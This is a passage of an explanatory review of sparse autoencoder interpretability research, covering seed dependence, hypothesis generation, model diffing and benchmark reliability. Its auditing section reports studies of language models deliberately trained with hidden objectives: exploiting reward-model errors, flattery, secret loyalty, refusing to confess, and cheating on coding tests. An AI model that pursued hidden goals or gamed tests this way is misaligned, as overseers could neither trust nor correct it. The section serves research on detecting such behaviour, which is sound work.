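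Korznikov and colleagues use a different calculation to argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot learn meaningful directions. They calculate that the probability of a given true feature lying within the allowed range of at least one of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is sound, but it only rules out a latent that points exactly at the feature. The closest of 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given feature, and from there a latent can turn until its cosine is about 0.67. This is below the 0.8 that counts as recovery in the synthetic test, but such a latent would still carry a lot of information about the feature.

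Several latents can also share a feature. One latent with a cosine of 0.6 can explain 36% of the feature's variance. If $m$ latents each have the same learned part and unrelated random parts, the learned parts add up in one direction while the random parts spread over many, and the share becomes

$$\frac{0.36\,m}{0.36\,m + 0.64}$$

With four latents it is 69%. An SAE that uses 160 latents per token has room for such groups, so it can reconstruct well without any one latent pointing straight at a feature. Whether the soft-frozen SAEs work this way is unknown, but they clearly depend on what they learn. Starting from uniformly drawn directions, the completely frozen decoder explains 0.430 of the variance, the soft-frozen one 0.785 and the trained one 0.852. Letting the directions turn by at most 37 degrees therefore recovers 84% of the gain from training the decoder freely, and in editing it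 recovers all of it.

The group chose the limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most decoder directions were still close to their random starts. After 10% of the steps, explained variance was 0.82, and many directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starts. The group describes this as lazy training, in which a network reduces its loss through tiny adjustments without finding new directions. Explained variance did rise before the decoder had moved far, but a cosine of 0.8 means a turn of 37 degrees, which is more than a tiny adjustment in a space where almost all other directions are nearly at right angles to the starting one.

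A better control would limit the learned part more tightly. A minimum cosine of 0.99, for example, would cap its length at 0.14. If the scores stayed high under such a limit, the argument that they depend little on learned directions would be much stronger.

### The revised version

Korznikov and colleagues had revised the paper by November 2026 and narrowed its conclusions. In the first abstract, they wrote that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features and "fail at their core task". They presented synthetic results for BatchTopK and JumpReLU in the main text but reported TopK's near-perfect recovery in an appendix, where they called it an artefact of the simplified setting. In the new abstract, they write that three of four designs recovered 7 to 9%, and they cover the exception in the main text.

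The overall conclusion has also changed from February, when it was that current SAEs do not reliably break down a model's internal mechanisms. The revised paper, like the abstract on the ICML 2026 site, concludes that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This claim about the metrics fits the evidence much better. The group now also advises researchers to look at the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail. By that standard, the abstract still uses too strong a word, "match", for the fully frozen decoder's reconstruction and editing.

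### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Even normally trained SAEs start from random weights, and these strongly affect which features an SAE learns, so training does not find one correct set. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one layer component in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed.

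The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so the latents of two SAEs must be paired before the SAEs can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

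By this definition, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, without requiring one-to-one pairs, gave essentially the same overlap, so that requirement did not cause the low figures.

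Earlier results had shown less dependence on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier overlaps above 90% on GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller and used the original ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK at similar sparsity. Overlap fell as SAEs grew or used more latents per token and rose with longer training. They attribute the differences between seeds to a loss with many local optima, and suspect that the abrupt cut-off in TopK makes them worse.

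A shared seed can hide this problem. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the popular Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. Another group had found that latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 matched well, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the shared seed.

The overlap figures also bear on the lazy-training argument. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs both learn the same feature $\mathbf{u}$ from unrelated starts $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$, with all three at right angles. The cosine between their latents is then

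$$(0.8\,\mathbf{r}_1 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u})\cdot(0.8\,\mathbf{r}_2 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}) = 0.36$$

Paulo and Belrose would not count this pair as shared. To reach the 0.7 threshold, each latent would need a learned part of at least $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$, so its cosine with its random start could be at most 0.55. In this simplified picture, the 30 to 42% of latents that recur must have moved well beyond the soft-frozen limit, so lazy training cannot fully explain ordinary SAEs. Korznikov's fully trained SAEs may have stayed closer to their starts than most, since they had more than twice as many latents as the Pythia SAEs and were trained on one-sixteenth as much text.

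A latent without a counterpart can still be meaningful. Shared latents had higher interpretability scores on average, but many unshared latents also scored well. One unshared latent, which scored 0.865, activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and seemed to activate on single characters inside words.

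Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs repeatedly on GPT-2, and their results also separated trained from random models. They found that the stable latents contribute most to reconstruction and to the model's predictions, while each unstable latent contributes little. With artificial data, they also reproduced cases where the unstable latents of different SAEs span a shared space. For example, if a feature occupies four dimensions, one SAE may describe it with four perpendicular directions and another with four equal mixtures of those directions. Every cosine between the two sets can then be 0.5 or −0.5, so none of the latents would count as shared, even though both sets span the same space.

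Conversely, latents that point in nearly the same direction may affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this on DINOv2, an image model, by checking whether removing a latent changed the output in the same way as removing its match from another SAE. The share of pairs that passed rose between layers 6 and 11. The paper recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have high cosine similarity.

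Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but that its latents are not a complete list of the features the model uses. Failing to find a latent for a concept in one SAE therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't represent the concept, because an SAE trained with another seed might have such a latent.

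## Finding unknown concepts in data and models

Most of the comparisons so far tested a concept that someone had already named, such as the phrase "living room", a harmful request, or a topic for the model to mention. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is why SAEs lost. Probes and prompts work well when people know what they are looking for, but an SAE is more useful when they don't, because it supplies a long list of possible concepts to search. The evidence for this reply is fairly good for text data. It is weaker for comparing models, where a language model that read the answers did about as well, and weaker still for audits, where SAEs added little.

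### Concepts as inputs and as answers

In detection, steering and the removal of dangerous knowledge, researchers start with a concept they have already chosen. AxBench, the 113-dataset study and the unlearning results that Google DeepMind cited all test tasks of this kind. In other tasks, researchers are looking for the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues call that concept unknown even if it is a familiar one. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

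SAEs unsurprisingly do worse on known concepts, they write, because a probe avoids the information lost in reconstruction and chat models learn to follow instructions. But a probe trained to predict clicks yields one direction that combines everything useful for the prediction, with no description of what those things are. An SAE narrows the possible concepts to a few thousand fairly specific ones, which a researcher can rank by how well they predict clicks.

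By the same argument, a latent can be useful even if it is unreliable. If a latent for protests stays at zero on half the headlines about protests, a detector built on it misses those headlines. But someone looking for hypotheses needs the latent only once, to get the idea. A person or a language model can then label whether each headline is about protests and test the idea without the SAE, which rules out false leads.

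This safeguard catches false leads, but it cannot reveal a concept that has no latent, or one whose latent has a description so wrong that nobody follows it up. The concepts a researcher finds may also depend partly on the SAE's random seed.

The first version of the paper had a blunter title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The ICML 2026 version drops the second half of that title, and Peng and colleagues now mention increasingly positive results on known concepts, including the steering results from Arad's team. They also concede that a reader who cares mainly about steering and similar tasks has no reason to be persuaded.

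One of their two main examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Experiments that intervened on the model supported the conclusion that it had planned the rhyme. A probe could have tested for "rabbit" only if someone had thought to look for it. The example illustrates the argument well, but Peng and colleagues report no results from a simpler method on the same couplets, so it does not show how SAEs compare with baselines. The other example does include baselines, and it is work by the same five people.

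### Hypotheses from labelled text

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs. The method takes texts with known outcomes, such as restaurant reviews and their star ratings, and proposes properties of the text that predict the outcome.

The SAE here does not explain a language model's inner workings. Its inputs are text embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that each represent a whole text, and it has only a few hundred to a few thousand latents because it needs to cover only one dataset. A regression then selects the useful latents. If $y_n$ is the outcome for text $n$ and $f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)$ is the activity of latent $i$, it minimises

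$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \Big(y_n - \sum_i \beta_i f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

The penalty sets most of the weights $\beta_i$ to exactly zero, and the method adjusts λ until 20 latents remain. For each latent, GPT-4o compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly and writes three descriptions. The method keeps the most accurate one as a hypothesis. To test it, GPT-4o-mini labels new texts for the described property, and a second regression checks whether the property still predicts the outcome when the other 19 properties are included.

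Movva and colleagues also prove that a good description of a predictive latent must itself be predictive. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text has the described property, and $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation $S(Z)$ is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without an active latent, and $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same for the description. Then

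$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(P(Z=0),\,P(\hat{Z}=0))}$$

Suppose a latent has a separation of 0.20, the latent and the property each occur in 5% of texts, and precision and recall are both 0.95. The two separations can differ by at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, so the description has a separation of at least 0.15. Real descriptions are less accurate, with an average F1 of 0.84, so the two separations could differ by 0.16 or more. Of the 15 significant hypotheses about headlines, 14 have a separation of 0.16 or less, so in practice the test on new texts matters much more than the theorem.

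The three rival methods are BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC. BERTopic groups texts by their embeddings and names each group. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its hidden units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20 on each dataset, with predictive performance in brackets (AUROC for headlines and speeches, the share of variance explained for reviews).

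| Method | Headlines and clicks | Reviews and ratings | Speeches in Congress and party | Total out of 60 | Cost and time for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 | $11.02, 10 hours |

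HypotheSAEs leads by a large margin in the number of separate findings and by a smaller margin in prediction. HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, though it did so partly with hypotheses such as disappointment with the meal overall, which essentially restates the rating. The SAE's hypotheses included food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices.

The conference version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* tests how much of HypotheSAEs' lead over its rivals comes from the SAE by replacing only that part of the method. The replacements were single coordinates of the embeddings, principal components, and the hidden units of a small network trained on the outcome. The best replacement produced 30 significant hypotheses, more than any of the three rivals. The SAE therefore accounts for 15 of the 21 hypotheses by which HypotheSAEs led NLParam, and the rest of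 the method for six. Descriptions of the SAE's latents were also more accurate, with an F1 of 0.84 against at most 0.64 for the replacements. This is some of the best evidence for SAEs in the debate, because it isolates their contribution on a task with a measurable result.

Three social scientists from outside the project rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. By majority vote, 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were both helpful and clear, against 7 for BERTopic, which came second. Some of the findings were new. Earlier research had listed 300 phrases typical of Republican or Democratic speeches. Counts of those phrases alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. For example, the old list included "oil companies", which does not show whether the speaker likes them, while the corresponding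 new hypothesis is that the speaker criticises them.

The weakest part of the comparison is the HypoGeniC baseline, which used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to propose hypotheses. To limit costs, Movva and colleagues also gave HypoGeniC and NLParam at most 20,000 examples, although the set of speeches had 114,000. A stronger model that can process far more text at once might close much of the gap.

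Others have since extended the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for variables the researcher chooses, which helps avoid findings that repeat what is already known. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to detecting AI-written text and reports that the cues it finds make strong classifiers.

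### Comparing datasets and models

Researchers can also use an SAE to look for patterns in text without a labelled outcome. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE released by Goodfire with 65,536 latents, then recorded each latent's highest activation in each document. The method uses only Llama's activations, so the documents can come from any source, including models whose own activations are not public.

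To compare two sets of documents, the team subtracts the frequency of each latent in one set from its frequency in the other. Comparing answers from ten leading models this way showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than the others. In the baselines, a language model read pairs of answers, listed the differences, and then summarised or grouped them. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences in frequency, on average, than the baselines' did, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. Much of the saving comes from the SAE having to process each answer only once, however many comparisons follow.

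Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, repeated this kind of comparison with an improved baseline and a different way of scoring. Neel Nanda worked on both papers. The new scores separate how often a behaviour occurs from how reliably it tells the models apart. For a hypothesis such as "model A uses more tables", let $f$ be the share of answer pairs in which a judge sees a difference in table use, and $a$ the share of those in which model A is the one that uses more. The difference in frequency is then

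$$f\,a - f\,(1-a) = f\,(2a-1)$$

A behaviour that occurs in 10% of the pairs and always identifies the right model gets a score of 0.1. One that occurs in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, gets the same score.

The two methods did about equally well by these measures on 500 new prompts, but their descriptions differed in style. For example, both found that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, but the SAE method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed the increase in tables, finding them in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The language-model method described behaviour in more general terms, and more of its hypotheses held up on the data that had produced them.

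Two of the three tests used models with a planted change, so Kempf and colleagues could see what each method missed. The first was a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice. Both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68 and contained more false statements. The second was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this, because the answers to the test prompts never made the assumption explicit. Access to the Gemma model's activations might have exposed it, but an SAE applied only to finished answers lacks that access.

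The result removes most of the case for SAEs on quality, though not necessarily on cost, which was half of Jiang's claim. Searching for correlations is a more promising use, because the number of possible pairs is too large for a language model to check by reading. For latents $i$ and $j$, Jiang and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

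Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents in which latent $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian and all 10 contain emojis. The score is 1 if no other document has emojis, and 0.5 if 90 others do. The team kept high-scoring pairs whose labels were largely unrelated, which removed obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". When they hid ten artificial documents with such patterns among 990 ordinary ones, the SAE method recovered the patterns. A language model that read the whole collection found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the documents.

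They also tested retrieval, in which a user describes a property and the system finds documents that have it. For "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetition, while the SAE method returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections, the SAE matched or beat the other methods in most cases, and combining it with the best of them worked better than either alone. This success does not fit the division into known and unknown concepts well, since the user names the property in advance. The SAE may have done well here because its latents respond to how a text is written as well as to its subject.

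### Errors and accidental cues in datasets

In the data used to train Tülu 3, an open chat model, Jiang and colleagues found an odd link between mathematical prompts and answers that expressed hope. Many of the answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct" because the model that wrote them had been instructed to include it. Tülu 3 learned to use the sentence too, sometimes even in answers to programming questions, if these had several parts and mentioned a character. A language model searching the same data had not found the link. Counting repeated sentences would need less compute, however, and as a baseline it should easily find a cue that is always worded the same way.

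Kantamneni and colleagues tried simpler methods on two similar discoveries, and the simpler methods worked both times. The first discovery involved CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on ungrammatical text, and when its activity didn't match a label, the label often looked wrong. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. This probably overestimates the error rate, since native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check. An ordinary logistic regression could have led to the same discovery, because most of the sentences it flagged as ungrammatical despite their labels were ungrammatical.

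All the classifiers were about equally accurate when the language models' vote served as the correct answer. But on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the latent did better than a probe on 128 latents, which in turn did considerably better than logistic regression. A classifier that copies the original labels perfectly gets all of these sentences wrong and all the others right, for an overall accuracy of 75%. One that gets half of them right needs to get only 83% of the others right to reach the same 75%. The latent was therefore less likely to repeat mistakes in the labels, but it must have made more mistakes on the other sentences. This makes it more useful for finding wrong labels than for replacing the classifier.

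The second case was a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI-written texts usually ended with a full stop, while many of the human ones ended with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about AI writing. The team also found this cue with logistic regression, by applying the classifier to 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it was most active.

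In both cases, the team made the discovery with the SAE and only then tried the baseline. Someone who already suspects punctuation will recognise it more easily in a probe's strongest examples. Google DeepMind's team similarly discovered from a latent that question marks were an accidental cue in its data on harmful requests, and doubted that it would have noticed this with linear probes alone. The team did not test this impression, but the results from Kantamneni's team do not contradict it, because they show only that a probe contains the evidence.

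The SAE also has a practical advantage, because its latents often already have published descriptions and can show several cues separately, while a probe blends them into one direction. But the descriptions can mislead. In the same study, a latent that recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 was described as being about the names of researchers and scientific authors, so someone reading only the descriptions would have missed it.

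### Audits of models with planted behaviour

An audit is the most important test of this argument for AI safety, because the auditor does not know what, if anything, is wrong with the model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model, and three discovered the hidden objective, using SAEs among other techniques. The exercise showed that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much they contributed, because the teams combined several methods and there were only four teams.

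In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and scepticism about AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

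Chatting alone succeeded in 35.5% of the runs. The three best tools needed no access to activations:

- Having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message raised success to 53.2%.
- Choosing the first words of its answer raised success to 51.6%.

These tools worked so well only when a second language model wrote many varied inputs for them. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the success rate stayed at about 35%. SAEs helped little on any type of model, and access to activations didn't help much in general either. On the easiest models, the five tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it slightly.

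SAEs helped in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. With chat alone, the agent recognised one of the models opposed to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE it succeeded in 8, because latents for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with two of the three best tools. This model was one of the 12 that the team had used to develop its tools, so these results may overstate how well all of them work.

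SAEs could plausibly do better than they did here. The tool showed latents only from 50 general prompts, and the agent could not choose its own. No version used a second model to write more varied inputs, the change that had made the other tools effective. The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it got. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The SAE tool showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have used this evidence, though the same agent managed to use the simpler tools.

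The SAE itself may also have had gaps. It was the same one Jiang's team used, and Goodfire had trained it on the ordinary Llama model, before any of the planted behaviours existed. About 4,000 of its latents have no published description, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that Goodfire may have removed latents for harmful concepts. That would be a sensible precaution for a public release, but it would make the SAE less useful for auditing.

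### Latents behind behaviour after fine-tuning

Sometimes an auditor knows that fine-tuning has made a model worse and wants to find out what changed inside it. Training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice, can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known attempt to explain this with SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues cite it as a case where SAEs exposed latents linked to problematic behaviour.

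This kind of search can identify something inside a model that a researcher could monitor or suppress, which reading the model's answers cannot do. Kempf's language-model method detected the Qwen model's harmful advice, but only as a change in behaviour. The right baseline is therefore another method that uses activations. A simple one is to compare a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and others did this, and an AI agent could infer the subject of the training from the differences much more accurately than it could by prompting. Activations are clearly informative about narrow fine-tuning, then, but it is less clear that researchers need an SAE to read them. An SAE might still help by splitting one overall difference into several parts with separate causes. To show that, a study would have to use the SAE to find a cause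 that the plain difference does not reveal, and then confirm it by changing the model.

### How to score discovery

Counting how many of a method's findings are true is easiest, but it rewards caution and ignores what the method missed. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have this limit. Tests with planted behaviours or hidden patterns avoid this problem because the experimenter knows everything there is to find. But these targets may be unusually easy to find, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces.

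On real data, a fair test could pool every method's findings, have people check them without knowing which method each came from, and then measure what fraction of the confirmed findings each method made. Suppose one method makes 20 confirmed findings, another makes 15, and 10 appear in both sets. The pool then holds 25 confirmed findings, and the methods made 80% and 60% of them, not counting anything both missed.

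A researcher who has seen the SAE's answer cannot give the baseline a fair trial, so different people or fresh copies of an agent should use each tool, with the same budget and the same help in writing inputs. The statistical test also has to correct for the number of hypotheses tried. At the usual threshold of 0.05, testing 60,000 useless latents would produce about 3,000 false discoveries. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) deals with this by applying formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses to those its SAE produces. The SAE was trained on other text, so the concepts are fixed before anyone looks at the data under study.

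Someone who already has simpler tools needs to know how much an SAE adds to them. The quiver-of-arrows test from the probing study can measure this if it counts the planted behaviours that an investigator finds with and without the SAE, on the same budget. Here too, adding an SAE can make the results worse, because a tool takes up time and can send an investigator after false leads, as several tools did in *AuditBench*. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool only as an addition to chat, so they compared an SAE with chat alone and with the other tools. An SAE that loses both comparisons could still find the few behaviours that text completion misses, but nobody has yet tested the two together on their models.

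## Revised proposals for evaluating sparse autoencoders

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and readable latents even if it has learned little about the model. SAE researchers have therefore proposed broader sets of tests, artificial data with known features, and controls with random weights. Each catches some failures that the older measures miss. But a 2026 audit found that two tests in the standard collection are unreliable. No proposal measures how well an SAE helps people discover unknown concepts.

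### A collection of eight tests

The standard collection of evaluations is *SAEBench*. Karvonen, Rager and their colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

| Test | Input | Calculation | Meaning of a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Web text | How well the model still predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction | The reconstruction keeps what the model needs |
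| Auto-interpretability | 14 passages for each of 1,000 latents | How accurately a language model predicts from a description which passages activate the latent | The descriptions fit the latents |
| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets | Accuracy of a linear classifier on one, two or five latents | A few latents are enough to recognise a concept |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Average of how often an edit changes the chosen attribute and how often it spares the others | Attributes can change independently |
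| Absorption | Words and their first letters | How much of the letter information comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter | General latents have few unexplained gaps |
| Unlearning | Questions on dangerous biology and on unrelated subjects | Lowest biology accuracy reached while accuracy on the other subjects stays above 99% | The SAE can remove knowledge with little side damage |
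| Spurious correlation removal | Biographies and product reviews with a misleading cue | How much accuracy a biased classifier regains without the latents for the cue | The cue has its own latents |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Biographies and reviews in several classes | Damage to one class's classifier minus average damage to the others | Different concepts have different latents |

For spurious correlation removal, the team trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier learns gender as well as profession, so it does badly on balanced data. The team then sets the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and calculates

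$$S = \frac{A_{\mathrm{after}} - A_{\mathrm{before}}}{A_{\mathrm{ideal}} - A_{\mathrm{before}}}$$

All three accuracies are measured on balanced data, and $A_{\mathrm{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74 and the ideal is 0.95, the score is 0.4. Targeted probe perturbation removes latents in a similar way. If removing the latents for dentists lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 0.30 and the other classifiers' accuracy by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25.

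These tests mainly rank SAEs against each other. The team kept several tasks on which other methods beat SAEs, so another method may work better for a task than even the best SAE in the collection. Unlike AxBench, none of the tests compares a latent with a prompt. RAVEL at least has a high score to compare SAEs against, since a supervised method reaches 0.87 on it.

Makelov and colleagues proposed in 2024 to build such a reference into every evaluation, using a supervised dictionary like the one they made for GPT-2 Small. Their editing test allows changes to any of the SAE's latents, whatever they mean, and counts how many changes are needed. This avoids penalising an SAE for dividing up the task differently from a person. However, each new task requires its own labels and a good understanding of what the model needs to perform it.

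### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but training for sparsity favours using only one.

Suppose the model represents the initial letter L and the word "lion" as perpendicular directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, each with strength 1, so that the activation on "lion" is $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. Two separate latents can reconstruct this activation perfectly with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent with the decoder direction $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$ can do the same with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of 1.41λ. The SAE therefore has a lower loss if the letter latent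 is active on "lamp" and "lemon" but stays at zero on "lion". Someone who reads the examples that most strongly activate the letter latent would label it "starts with L" and have no reason to suspect the exception.

To measure absorption, the *SAEBench* team trains a linear probe to find the letter's direction $\mathbf{p}$. For each word, the team then compares what the main letter latents $M$ and the other latents $O$ contribute along this direction:

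$$A = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{i \in O} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p} + \sum_{i \in M} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

If the letter latent contributes 1 on "lion" and the lion latent contributes 3, then $A$ is 0.75. A word counts as 0 if the main latents supply its whole letter signal. The team averages over all words that the probe classifies correctly and reports one minus the average, so higher is better. Under the team's settings, any latent outside the main ones counts if its contribution is positive, however small, so the measure can also pick up overlap unrelated to absorption.

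First letters are convenient because the correct answer is always known, but they are only one kind of general concept. Paulo and colleagues used the absorption test to compare SAEs with transcoders, which predict a model component's output from its input. The two showed similar absorption, but the results were noisy. The unlearning and concept-removal tests could not be applied to transcoders, because those tests require latents that hold all the information at a given point in the model.

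### Reconstruction and the success of Matryoshka SAEs

Better reconstruction did not reliably predict better scores on the other tests in *SAEBench*. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss of the seven designs, and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth. But at an L0 between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two tests that remove latents from classifiers. The original ReLU design was worst at reconstruction, but large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest on probing with a single latent.

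The nested structure of Matryoshka SAEs may explain their low absorption. The smallest dictionary may have no latent for "lion", so its letter latent has to help reconstruct the activations on that word.

Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved readability and loss recovered, but made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Larger dictionaries would therefore have looked better on the older measures alone. The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and the lead in spurious correlation removal did not appear on Pythia-160M.

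### An audit of the tests

Chanin, who had also worked on the collection, audited six of its tests in May 2026, including a newer version of sparse probing. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores must be about $3.93\,s$ apart for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
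|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Original probing test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The two tests at the bottom of the table, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, had worse problems than noise. When they removed 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs trained. This could happen even if the tests were valid, because training could split concepts across more latents and make them harder to remove. Results on artificial data with known features are stronger evidence against the tests. Spurious correlation removal with 10 latents ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above a perfect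 one, and with 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to score lower. Scores on targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents barely correlated with how well an SAE's decoder matched the true features. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

Two of the five Matryoshka wins are therefore weak evidence. The wins on RAVEL and probing are more credible. Chanin did not audit the absorption test because it is meant to diagnose one specific fault. The evidence still favors Matryoshka SAEs, but less strongly than the original results suggested.

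Probing on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni's team was the most reliable test, but even it did not separate similar SAEs well. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of nested dictionaries, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, the best variant was different for each seed, so a small improvement from a single training run may be entirely due to chance.

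### Weighting readability by frequency

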